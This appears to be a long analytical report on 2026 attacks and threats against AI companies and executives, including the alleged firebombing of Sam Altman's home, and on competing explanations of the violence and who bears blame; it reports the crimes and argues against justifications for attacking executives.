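| April 12, 2026 | Gunfire near Altman's home | Two arrests, motive unexplained |
| April 15, 2026 | Man in Anthropic's lobby says an executive will be killed | Alleged |
| September 2026 | Vandals damage the Mila institute in Montreal | Damage proved, culprits unknown |
| November 2026 | Man in South Korea tells Claude he will blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Alleged, case closed |

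### Driverless cars

People were attacking robots in public before ChatGPT existed. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, began testing its cars in Chandler, Arizona, in 2017. Over the next two years, people there attacked the cars at least two dozen times. They threw rocks, tried to force the cars off the road and threatened the people inside. Also in 2017, homeless people in San Francisco who felt harassed by an animal charity's security robot reportedly knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors.

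The later attacks on Waymo's cars did more damage, but few had much to do with AI. In February 2024 a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo, and someone threw in a firework that started a fire and destroyed the car. In June 2025 people at protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles set several Waymos on fire. Some protesters distrusted the cars' cameras, which can supply video to the police. Waymos are also easy to attack, because anyone can summon one with an app and it stops when someone stands in front of it. Late that year a group in Los Angeles vandalized another Waymo, shortly after one had reportedly killed a popular neighborhood cat in San Francisco.

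People can be angry at Waymo because one of its cars killed a cat, because the cars carry cameras, or because the company tests its product on public streets. The number of burned taxis is therefore a poor measure of hostility to the laboratories that make chatbots.

### Stop AI and the lockdown at OpenAI

Stop AI, a small group based in Oakland, wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do nearly all the mental work people do. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 after meeting through PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful models. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that the two men wanted to use civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* ranks Stop AI as the most radical of those groups. Reichstadter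 told UnHerd that AI systems could become powerful enough "to control the world", even without being conscious.

The group became known for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices until police arrested its members. Several went on trial, hoping to present the danger of human extinction from AI to a jury. In November 2025, an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office served Altman with a subpoena in the case while he was on stage at a public event. Reichstadter had also gone without food for weeks outside Anthropic's office that September. Blocking a door can be a crime, but neither that nor a hunger strike harms other people.

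One of Stop AI's leaders said Kirchner punched him in late 2025 during a disagreement about the organization. The group expelled Kirchner, and he disappeared days later. Its members feared he might attack OpenAI, so they warned the company and the police.

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that the company told headquarters employees to shelter in place. An internal alert said that an activist had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and might have tried to acquire weapons, according to *Wired* reporting summarized by Techdirt. Stop AI publicly named Kirchner the next day. No attack took place, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

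The public evidence against Kirchner is therefore what his former colleagues and OpenAI said about him. The colleagues had little reason to invent a danger that would embarrass their own group, so their fear was probably sincere, but that does not show that he had a plan. Stop AI itself raised the alarm, which counts against treating it as a violent organization.

*The Wall Street Journal* later described Kirchner as part of a larger Bay Area movement. Young people in it have given up careers to join think tanks, nonprofits and street protest groups that oppose the industry, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'*. Most of that work is ordinary advocacy. Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Fortune that people easily confuse groups that raise awareness of AI's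 dangers with groups that want to destroy technology by force.

### April 10, 2026

The federal government's account of the attack on Altman's home comes from *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. It alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, traveled to San Francisco to kill the chief executive of a major AI company, whom it does not name. According to the release, he approached the executive's home, threw a Molotov cocktail and ran away.

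He then went to the company's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and recovered incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

Prosecutors rely heavily on the document, which opposed AI and called for killing AI executives and their investors. It contained names and purported addresses, an appeal for others to join in, and an admission of the attempt to kill the chief executive. Investigators later learned that Moreno-Gama had emailed a version to his former college in Texas on the day of the attack. According to the Associated Press article *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the document discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

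The firebomb landed on top of a metal gate and started a small fire. Nobody was hurt at the house or at OpenAI, about three miles away. Authorities give slightly different times for the attack, between 3:30 and 4 a.m. Hours later Altman published a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it would discourage the next attacker. He also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

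Moreno-Gama had limited contact with organized opponents of AI. PauseAI told the Associated Press that he had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI said one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Nothing in PauseAI's account suggests that anyone in the forum knew of a plan.

### The charges against Moreno-Gama

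Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The second charge can apply to a firebomb, which federal law counts as a firearm.

Neither charge is for terrorism. The Associated Press quoted the U.S. attorney, Craig Missakian, as saying that authorities "will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". In the press release, he said they would do so if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama was trying to change public policy or coerce officials.

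The state's case against him is much more serious because it includes two counts of attempted murder. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins alleges that he tried to kill Altman and a security guard at the house. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists six more charges over the attack on the house, including arson of the gate and igniting a destructive device with intent to murder, and three over OpenAI's headquarters, including attempted arson of an occupied building. Jenkins said the state charges carry sentences of 19 years to life. She also alleges that he traveled with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets.

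After Moreno-Gama's first court appearance on April 14, his public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters, "This case is a property crime at best," according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. Ward said that day that her client had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, and she suggested that prosecutors were trying to curry favor with Altman, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

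The two sides argued longest over bail, later in May. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that Ward asked Judge Kenneth Wine to release Moreno-Gama or set bail at $10,000. She described him as a community college student with a pizzeria job and no criminal record, whose mental health had declined. He had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. Her colleague Nuha Abusamra asked whether the court would treat the case the same way if the alleged victim were not a billionaire.

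The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, called that suggestion offensive. She said Moreno-Gama had spent weeks planning to rent a car, get a gun, drive to California and find Altman, and that it was "frankly luck" that nobody died. She also complained that the defense had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Judge Wine kept Moreno-Gama in jail, accepting that he might be seriously mentally ill but finding clear and convincing evidence that he was dangerous. Wine added that it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at a house, "no matter how incompetently".

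Attempted murder requires an intent to kill and a direct step toward doing it, but not an injury, so the lack of injuries is only a weak defense. The fact that the firebomb hit a gate could still help the defense if it suggests that the defendant did not mean to kill. The document is strong evidence that he intended to kill, provided that he wrote it and meant it.

Mental illness matters more because California law lets a defendant argue that it kept him from forming the intent a crime requires. On July 8, Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Her claim could support that argument. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, but a psychotic person can still rent a car and follow a plan, so the weeks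 of preparation do not rule out psychosis. The public cannot judge her claim without the medical records, and prosecutors say they have seen little of them.

The court also heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, a program in which some defendants get treatment and can have their charges dismissed if they complete it. His lawyers were not pursuing it at that point.

Police have also looked for an accomplice. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a *San Francisco Chronicle* report that a young woman called Moreno-Gama's hotel on April 8 to request a late checkout for him. He had checked in on April 6. He spent the night of April 8 in Redding, in far northern California, and returned to the hotel on April 9. Authorities have not explained the trip. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered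 to him. The gun fits the district attorney's account, but the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend or relative could have made it without knowing why he was there.

The preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial, was due on August 19, after Moreno-Gama asked for more time. There seems to be no public report of whether it took place that day or what the outcome was. He was also still facing the federal charges in July.

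### The gunfire two days later

In the early hours of April 12, someone fired a gun from a car near Altman's home. The evidence is poor that this was a second attack on him, as many reports presented it. In *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026), the San Francisco Police Department says it traced the car to a 25-year-old woman and arrested her and a 23-year-old man. Officers seized three guns from a home and booked both people for negligent discharge, the crime of firing a gun recklessly. The statement gives no motive and does not mention Altman or AI.

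Fox News' *Two arrested possible shooting near OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026) cites a San Francisco Standard report that the car stopped near Altman's property and someone fired from the passenger window, which explains why an attack on him was suspected. But OpenAI, which had good reason to take a threat to Altman seriously, told Fox News that the incident was unrelated to him and that nothing indicated his home was the target. Four days after the shooting, Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, still called it unclear whether the home had been targeted.

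Fox News also wrote that police had charged the pair. In California, police can book people into jail, but a prosecutor decides whether to file charges, and no such decision seems to be public. The shooting does not belong in a count of attacks on AI leaders unless evidence of a motive appears.

### Threats against company staff

On April 15, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee through a secured entrance into Anthropic's lobby. He showed a security guard an envelope marked with a senior executive's name, said the executive was "going to be killed", and said he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the incident in July, based on records it had seen, and The Currency republished the report as *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives*.

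The man's words could be a threat, a sincere warning about somebody else, or a sign of delusion. A security team has to take all three seriously because it can't tell them apart in a lobby. A researcher who counts the visit as a threat is guessing what the man intended.

Anthropic has begun to report threats routinely to police departments across the country, according to The American Prospect. The company told the *Journal* that it tracks people of concern over time to notice when their behavior escalates. It was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to police. That suggests some people threaten the same target repeatedly, in which case there are fewer people making threats than incidents.

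The case in South Korea shows that a frightening threat can have little substance. In a conversation with Claude in November 2026, a man in his 40s threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters in California. Anthropic reportedly passed his message and user information to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. On December 2 officers went to his home in Namyangju, near Seoul, while a tactical unit reportedly stood by.

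The officers found no explosives or other hazardous materials and closed the case. Police said he had apparently been joking after the chatbot's answers frustrated him, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). He was across the Pacific from the building and apparently had no means of attacking it.

### Sabotage in Berlin and vandalism in Montreal

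Europe's most disruptive attack was much less connected to AI than its claimed motive suggests. In January 2026 arsonists burned power cables in southwest Berlin, cutting off about 45,000 households in freezing weather, some for days. A letter signed "Vulkangruppe" ("Volcano Group"), a name that far-left saboteurs have used for years, claimed responsibility and denounced AI's energy use, fossil fuels and the rich. A letter under the same name had claimed the March 2024 arson that stopped production at Tesla's factory outside Berlin.

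Anyone can send such a letter, and AI was one of its many complaints. If the target was the technology industry, the attack mostly harmed other people, because most of those who lost heat and light were ordinary residents.

In mid-September 2026, vandals in Montreal smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at the building of Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute, and damaged a nearby AI company's building. One slogan read "burn the data centers". Police thought a group of about ten people was responsible. They questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene and released her without conditions (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, citing Canadian news coverage).

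The police described damage to windows and walls, so "ransack" is too strong. Wilkins also presents the vandalism as proof that people will take matters into their own hands if elected officials ignore them. The actions of ten people with spray paint don't prove that, and nobody knows whether they had ever approached an official. The slogan makes hostility to AI a very likely motive for the vandalism, but nobody can say the same about the gunfire in San Francisco.

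Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and is among the best-known scientists calling for tighter control of advanced AI. That makes Mila an odd target for anyone worried about extinction. The attackers may have objected to something else, or picked the most prominent AI building in the city.

### The limits of incident counts

Nobody has compiled a record of AI-related incidents comparable to Loadenthal's count of more than 11,000 illegal acts linked to the environmental and animal rights movements. Journalists instead list recent incidents, and the totals depend on what they include. A broad list for April 2026 would have five entries in ten days: the shooting at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis, the firebomb, the attempted break-in at OpenAI, the gunfire near Altman's home, and the visit to Anthropic's lobby. A strict list would include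 only violence against an AI company or its leaders in which prosecutors have charged someone and there is evidence of a motive concerning AI. It would contain only the events of April 10, all allegedly carried out by one man.

Companies also control much of the information about these incidents. The public learned about the man in Anthropic's lobby three months later, and only because the *Journal* saw the records. Other companies may have had similar visitors and not disclosed them. When a company starts reporting threats more often, the number of threats can seem to rise even if it hasn't. If people made 100 threats in each of two years, and a company reported ten in the first year and 60 in the second, police would record a sixfold increase. AI companies can also find threats that most businesses would never see, because some customers type them into the product.

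Publicity has a similar effect. After April 10, reporters had a reason to connect a broken window or a stray bullet to AI, and they may have overlooked comparable incidents before then.

Serious attacks are so rare that even a complete list would reveal little about the trend. If they occurred at random at a steady average of two a year, about one year in seven would still have four or more. A cluster like that of April 2026 could therefore occur without any lasting change in the danger, or it could be the start of a real increase. Determining which would take several more years of consistent records.

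Hostility to AI appears to have motivated at least some of the crimes, since the slogan in Montreal is hard to read any other way. If prosecutors are right about Moreno-Gama, he was willing to kill out of that hostility. Famous executives are at risk, and so are the guards and receptionists who meet intruders at the door.

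## Explanations of the violence and the dispute over blame

Millions of Americans share some of the opinions that prosecutors attribute to Daniel Moreno-Gama, but almost none of them have attacked anyone. An explanation of the violence therefore has to account for why a particular person acted, as well as why so many people are angry. Most explanations account better for the widespread anger than for an individual's decision to attack.

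### Lubrano's three kinds of grievance

*A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) traces anti-technology extremism to the belief that technology threatens people's material, ontological and existential security. Material grievances concern work and money. People may lose their jobs, for instance, or resent that a few owners keep the gains. Ontological grievances concern identity and purpose. A translator, for example, may feel that software has made twenty years of skill worthless, even if she still has clients. Existential grievances concern the survival of humanity, nature or civilization.

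Extremists combine these fears by treating technology as one self-sustaining machine in which people are only cogs, a view close to Kaczynski's. At a panel in July, Lubrano said that being an anti-technology extremist without dealing with Kaczynski was like being a communist without dealing with Marx, according to The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026). He thinks AI has become a major target because it provokes all three kinds of fear and has come to stand for technological change in general.

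The three categories are easy to apply only when attackers have explained their motives. Moreno-Gama's writings on extinction clearly fit the existential category. The letter about the Berlin power cables contained complaints about both the rich and the climate, so it fits both the material and existential categories. The note at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis read "NO DATA CENTERS", and whoever wrote it could have been angry about electricity bills, noise or the risk of human extinction.

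Moreno-Gama may not be an anti-technology extremist in Lubrano's sense, which requires wanting to eradicate technology. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*, he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" online, a reference to Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which people destroy all thinking machines but keep their spaceships. A nickname is weak evidence, but his reported writings are also about AI rather than technology as a whole.

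Lubrano sees the April attacks as part of an escalation that has gone on quietly for about fifteen years. He points to less famous events from the same few weeks. In France, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical equipment near Bourges and cut power to arms factories. In Rome, police detained a man who allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers and planned attacks inspired by Kaczynski. But he acknowledges that the records are incomplete and that researchers have misclassified many attacks, so he cannot show that the number of attacks is rising. The sabotage near Bourges might also have had more to do with weapons than with technology.

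### The accountability gap

In April 2026, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, published an argument about why AI in particular might lead to violence. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) summarizes it.

Veilleux-Lepage begins with how AI spreads a decision over many people. Suppose a government agency's software rejects a man's claim for disability benefits. The official who signs the letter did not make the decision. The engineers finished their work months earlier and had never heard of the man. The agency relied on the supplier's tests, and the supplier built its product on another company's model. All of them contributed, but the man cannot point to anyone who decided to refuse him. Veilleux-Lepage calls this the accountability gap.

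People rarely act on anger until they have somebody to blame, so Veilleux-Lepage expects them to direct it at whoever or whatever is visible, such as a famous chief executive, a councilman who supported a data center, or the data center itself. AI's rapid spread makes this more likely because courts, regulators and unions take years to respond to a new kind of harm, and people who get no help in the meantime may decide that lawful complaint is useless. He also expects attackers to choose easier targets as executives become better protected, which would put local officials in more danger.

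Veilleux-Lepage presents this as a theory and has not tested it on a representative set of cases. He does not predict how much violence there will be, and takes most of his examples from North America and Western Europe. In his view, grievances like these are a condition for violence but not enough to cause it. He considers many of the grievances justified, and warns that treating critics of AI as extremists would only convince more of them that nobody will listen.

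The accountability gap theory fits the attack on Sam Altman's home poorly. Moreno-Gama reportedly wrote about extinction, which he called "a race to the grave", not about losing a job or having a claim refused by software. It is also easy to tell who is responsible for the danger he feared, because Altman and other company heads are openly building the technology and signed a public statement acknowledging the risk of extinction. Veilleux-Lepage recognizes the difference and treats fear of extinction as a separate route to violence, in which the harm lies entirely in the future. The Altman case would then be explained by a belief that no institution will stop the companies in time, without any need for the accountability gap.

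The shooting at Gibson's home fits this explanation somewhat better. A city commission approved the data center and Gibson had only spoken in favor of it, so the attacker may have picked the most recognizable person involved. But Gibson had taken a clear public position, which makes the case very different from one in which people can't tell who made the decision.

The people who come closest to Veilleux-Lepage's description have gone to court. Megan Garcia and the Raines each lost a child, and the companies they sued denied responsibility or tried to have the case dismissed. Harm that nobody seems to have decided on is also not new. Patients whose insurers refuse to pay for treatment have long had to deal with a chain of clerks, doctors and rules, and in 1995 Kaczynski complained about a system that nobody controls. AI may make such harm more common, but no one has yet shown that it increases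 violence.

### Imitation of the Thompson killing

There is direct evidence that Moreno-Gama had Luigi Mangione in mind. According to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of *The Last Invention*, a podcast about AI. He apparently hoped others would imitate him. A Fortune headline quotes the document police recovered as saying that if he was going to advocate killing, "then I must lead by example".

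Imitation explains the form of the attack better than the motive. Mangione's grievance was with health insurers, not AI companies, but he was an example of a young man who attacked a chief executive and became a hero to many strangers. Someone who already feared human extinction from AI could copy his method for a different reason.

The dates suggest that the first of the two most serious attacks of April 2026 did not inspire the second. Moreno-Gama checked into his San Francisco hotel on the day of the shooting at Gibson's home in Indianapolis, after what prosecutors describe as weeks of planning. He could have heard about the shooting before he threw the firebomb, but it was not why he made the trip.

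Lubrano worries that the attack on Altman's home will inspire its own copycats. In June, authorities foiled a plan to attack a mixed martial arts event at the White House. The National reports that the Justice Department listed opposition to AI data centers among several motives. There seems to be no public evidence that those suspects, or anyone else, were responding to Moreno-Gama's appeal.

### Mental illness

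Moreno-Gama's lawyer, Diamond Ward, says he was in acute psychosis during the attack. She told ABC7 San Francisco that he was a young man "who got lost" and accused the district attorney of oversimplifying the case. If she is right, illness may explain why he acted when others with the same fears did not.

Even if Moreno-Gama was mentally ill, that would not explain why he chose Altman. Delusions often draw on what a person has been reading and worrying about, and another man in the same condition might have become fixated on a neighbor or the CIA. Fleming similarly argues that Kaczynski's psychology may account for his violence but not for his choice of victims. Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's online forum about two years before the attack but started seeing a psychiatrist only that February. The Soufan Center describes his online writing as moving from an interest in AI safety to a fear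 of extinction and finally to praise for martyrdom. He may have been talking himself into violence, or an illness may have been getting worse. Both could easily be true, since people can be ill for a long time before they see a doctor.

Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, thought the April attackers seemed too disturbed to understand that a few bullets would not stop AI. But badly overestimating what violence can achieve is weak evidence of mental illness, because many people with no psychiatric diagnosis have done it. A diagnosis by itself is also a poor explanation for the attacks, since most people with psychosis never attack anyone.

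### Closed political channels

According to a common theory, people turn to political violence when lawful methods seem hopeless. Newton gives reasons why OpenAI's opponents might feel that way. The company lobbied against a California safety bill that the governor then vetoed, pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act, and sent a sheriff's deputy to serve a subpoena at the home of a man whose nonprofit supported another California bill. OpenAI was using its legal rights, but a critic could reasonably conclude that its calls for democratic oversight were insincere.

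Many political channels were open in April 2026. States were passing AI safety laws, and towns across the country were turning data centers away. But this would not have reassured someone who wanted AI development to stop altogether, because no legislature was close to ordering that. Moreno-Gama might therefore have considered those channels closed to him.

His contact with protest groups also suggests that he chose to turn away from lawful politics, although nobody had prevented him from marching, writing to Congress or joining a blockade. Stop AI said he asked on its forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" According to KRDO, the group told him it would, and he stopped posting there.

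The Indianapolis shooting fits the theory better, because it came five days after opponents of the data center lost the vote. But they had been heard and the project had been put to a vote, so the fit is only partial. Opponents also lost many other data center disputes that year without a shooting. Veilleux-Lepage thinks New York's pause on large data centers will help because it gives officials time to publish studies of water use and other effects. If he is right, places with such pauses should see fewer threats, but nobody appears to have checked.

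### Whether AI is becoming a terrorist cause

In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, McCabe (2026) considers anti-AI violence alongside the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. The history is relevant because one man can carry out an attack, but a lasting cause needs ideas that strangers can adopt without meeting him and people who will continue after his arrest.

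Opponents of AI who favor violence already have ideas to draw on. Kaczynski's essay is easy to find, and Lubrano told the July panel that he is more popular now than when he was sending bombs, partly because younger people share his quotations without knowing much about his victims. There is much less sign of people ready to carry on the attacks. Members of the radical environmental and animal rights movements committed thousands of illegal acts over almost four decades, supported by cells, newsletters and funds for prisoners. According to prosecutors, one man acting alone carried out the only attack on an AI leader that has led to charges. The name "Vulkangruppe" has been used repeatedly, but it was linked to far-left sabotage in Germany long before the letter about AI.

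The environmental example also shows that activists can pursue a cause for decades without killing many people. A lasting campaign against AI might consist mostly of property damage, such as burned cables and broken windows.

### Why widespread hostility predicts little

In Quinnipiac's March survey, 38% of American adults were very concerned about AI, or roughly 100 million of about 270 million people. Suppose that in one year ten people attack an AI executive, a laboratory or an official who supports a data center, all of them from this group. Ten is deliberately high, because few incidents have a proven link to AI.

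The chance that a person who is very concerned about AI will carry out an attack is then one in 10 million, compared with one in 27 million for an adult chosen at random. The very concerned person is almost three times as likely to carry out an attack, but will almost certainly not carry one out.

Even a good test would flag far more harmless people than attackers. A questionnaire that correctly identified 99% of future attackers and cleared 99% of everyone else would be far better than any real method. If all 100 million people took it, it would probably catch all ten attackers, but it would also flag about a million harmless people, so only about one in 100,000 of those flagged would be dangerous. Preparations are much more informative than opinions, because very few people buy a gun and drive across the country to find an executive.

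The same problem weakens every explanation based on a common experience. Millions of people have lost work, distrust their government, feel that nobody is accountable, or have read that AI may kill everyone, but very few of them attack anyone. Veilleux-Lepage replies that the conditions he describes are necessary for violence but not sufficient. That is a fair reply, but it means his theory cannot be used to predict who will attack or when. Public worry does not explain the timing either, because it has hardly changed since 2023.

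Widespread hostility can still increase the number of attacks. If one in 10 million very concerned people attacks someone, an increase from 100 million such people to 200 million would raise the number of attacks from ten to twenty. Attackers may also have more reason to expect approval when more of the public is hostile.

### Who blames whom

Altman was among the first to suggest what was to blame for the firebombing. A few days earlier, *The New Yorker* had published a long profile of him by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than 100 people and questioned whether he could be trusted. In a blog post after the attack, Altman called the article "incendiary" and said someone had warned him that it made things more dangerous for him. He wrote that he had dismissed the warning and now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", as quoted in TheWrap's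 *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*.

He did not say outright that the profile caused the attack, though Robert Wright, in NonZero Newsletter, read him as suggesting it. The evidence is against that explanation. The profile appeared only a few days before the attack, so it cannot have started a plan that prosecutors say took weeks. Moreno-Gama's reported writings also concern the survival of humanity, not Altman's honesty.

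Much of the post was conciliatory. Altman wrote that he empathized with anti-technology sentiments, apologized to people he had hurt, and argued that democratic government should remain more powerful than companies. He asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". An OpenAI spokesperson said that violence had no place in a democracy, regardless of the victim's laboratory or side of the debate, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

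Newton replied that AI executives had themselves made the debate more heated. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and last year he compared building it to the Manhattan Project. Elon Musk spoke in 2014 of "summoning the demon". Newton could not see what calming down would mean if such statements were true, and he found Altman's request hollow because Altman's company fights regulation. The journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in The Week's *AI*, similarly complained that executives seem shocked when people finally take their warnings seriously.

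Veilleux-Lepage objects less to the warnings than to what he calls "AI evangelism", the message that AI will change everything and nobody can stop it. He thinks this may leave vulnerable people desperate. His argument has some force because people who are told that AI is inevitable, rather than only dangerous, are left with nothing they can do about it. The message also serves the companies, since a government has little reason to restrain something it cannot prevent. But executives have promoted many earlier technologies as inevitable without anyone firebombing their homes, and nobody has shown that the message influenced Moreno-Gama.

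Others blamed those who campaign against extinction risk. Some online commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist", and PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) accuses a handful of them of using the attack to discredit everyone who worries about AI. The companies also criticize each other's warnings. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told employees in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear". Sundar Pichai of Google has avoided the argument by presenting AI as a gradual improvement to existing products, according to Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story*.

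Dario Amodei rejects the idea that his warnings made AI unpopular. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison posted on his blog in August, he called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He thinks ordinary people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and that AI is only the latest thing they distrust. He wrote that curing cancer would win people back but advertising would not, and that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet kept their big promises (Willison, 2026).

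The surveys partly support Amodei. Distrust of AI companies was already high in 2024 and has not grown since, and half of Americans have never heard of him. However, his forecasts about jobs have reached many people who do not know his name. He also has an obvious interest in an explanation that clears his warnings of blame. And he was explaining why the public dislikes AI, not why someone would throw a firebomb; a man who expects AI to kill everyone is unlikely to be reassured by benefits such as a cure for cancer.

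### Condemnation and sympathy

Organizations that warn about extinction from AI condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called it "despicable" and "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Stop AI said it had always kept to nonviolent activism. Fortune reported that both Stop AI and PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had never been a member.

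PauseAI gave the fullest account of its contact with Moreno-Gama. Its moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message, and they banned him after the attack. One moderator began deleting his posts, as is normal after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need them. PauseAI also argued that peaceful movements prevent violence, because without them frightened people would act alone with nobody to urge restraint. This is plausible, although two years in the forum did not restrain Moreno-Gama. It is also hard to test, because if the forum restrained others, there would be no incident to record.

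Some people online welcomed the attack. Lubrano quotes a comment that it "should be a nightly occurrence", and others compared Moreno-Gama to Mangione and called him a hero. One Reddit user wrote that violence would become much more common if companies kept turning what it means to be human into a commodity. The Week presents this comment as a justification of the attack, though the user could also have been predicting violence they dreaded.

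The Soufan Center surveyed the reaction and found a "limited but notable" number of supportive messages, far fewer than after Brian Thompson's murder. Thompson died, and the hunt for his killer was in the news for days, whereas the firebomb at Altman's home burned a gate and police made an arrest within hours. Given these differences, the smaller number of messages does not necessarily mean that people like AI executives better than insurance executives.

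### Whether a warning makes its author responsible

Suppose an engineer finds cracks in a dam and warns the town below that it may collapse. A frightened resident then shoots the dam's owner. The shooting might never have happened without her warning, so she is part of its cause, but she is not to blame for it. She told people something true that they needed to know, and the resident made his own decision to kill. If she were to blame, she should have kept quiet, which would have put the whole town in greater danger.

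If she had exaggerated the cracks to get attention, she would be at fault for the needless fear. She would share responsibility for the shooting if she had said that the owner deserved to die and published his address, or if she had known that the resident was loading a gun and told nobody. Sincerity is therefore not a complete defense, because a sincere person can still be careless about the evidence or call for murder.

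The engineer can show the town the cracks, but nobody can show that AI will cause extinction, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Anyone who tells millions of people that they may all die can foresee that a few will react badly. The speaker therefore has a duty to be honest about the uncertainty, to say plainly that violence is wrong, and to act on signs of danger. The speaker has no duty to stay silent, because if the warning is right, silence could lead to far more deaths than it prevents. On the public evidence, PauseAI and Stop AI met this standard with Moreno-Gama. Both enforced rules against violent talk, and neither is known to have had any sign that he was planning violence.

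It is more reasonable to blame neither *The New Yorker* nor Altman for the firebomb than to blame both. Someone who blames the magazine because its article made readers angry at Altman should, by the same standard, also blame Altman, who told readers to fear for their lives. Journalists are responsible for making a profile accurate and fair, and a powerful man's trustworthiness is a proper subject for one.

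Executives do have a responsibility that other speakers lack. When a chief executive warns of extinction while building more powerful models, the public is entitled to demand an explanation, and to make him stop if the explanation is poor. But he is responsible for the technology he builds, not for attacks on him. As Newton wrote, pointing out that Altman has long talked about the risks does not suggest that he deserved to be attacked.

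### Arguments for attacking executives

Defenders of violence against executives most often appeal to self-defense. They argue that if AI may kill everyone, killing the people who build it protects billions. But self-defense justifies deadly force only against an immediate threat that nothing milder can stop. Extinction from AI is an uncertain and disputed danger, and Altman was not about to cause it while asleep at home. The argument would also justify killing AI's opponents, since someone convinced that AI will soon cure cancer could claim that PauseAI's organizers are killing millions of patients by delaying it.

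The attack would also have to work. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, it named a replacement the same day. Killing him would leave the company's models, computers and engineers in place, along with several competitors in the United States and China. Intimidation sometimes works, as it did on Yorkshire's small workshops in 1812, but the large mills kept their shearing frames even after William Horsfall's murder. Violence today might frighten a part-time councilman or a junior researcher into quitting, but is much less likely to stop a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

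Some people say executives deserve violence because their companies have harmed people and nobody has punished them, without claiming that violence would help. The Raines' lawsuit is meant to examine whether Altman is to blame for a death, with evidence and a chance for him to respond. An attacker decides that question alone, without any such process. He also endangers people whom nobody accuses of anything. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama tried to kill a security guard as well as Altman, who lives with his husband and their small child.

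The claim that only violence works is wrong about the United States in 2026, where opponents of AI have won votes, lawsuits and strikes. They have not halted AI development and may never do so. But failing to persuade a majority does not give anyone the right to impose his view by force, however sure he is. Someone who concludes that he must kill a stranger to save the world has probably made a mistake, and if he is acting alone, there may be nobody to point it out.

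## Protection, policing and the surveillance of critics in 2026

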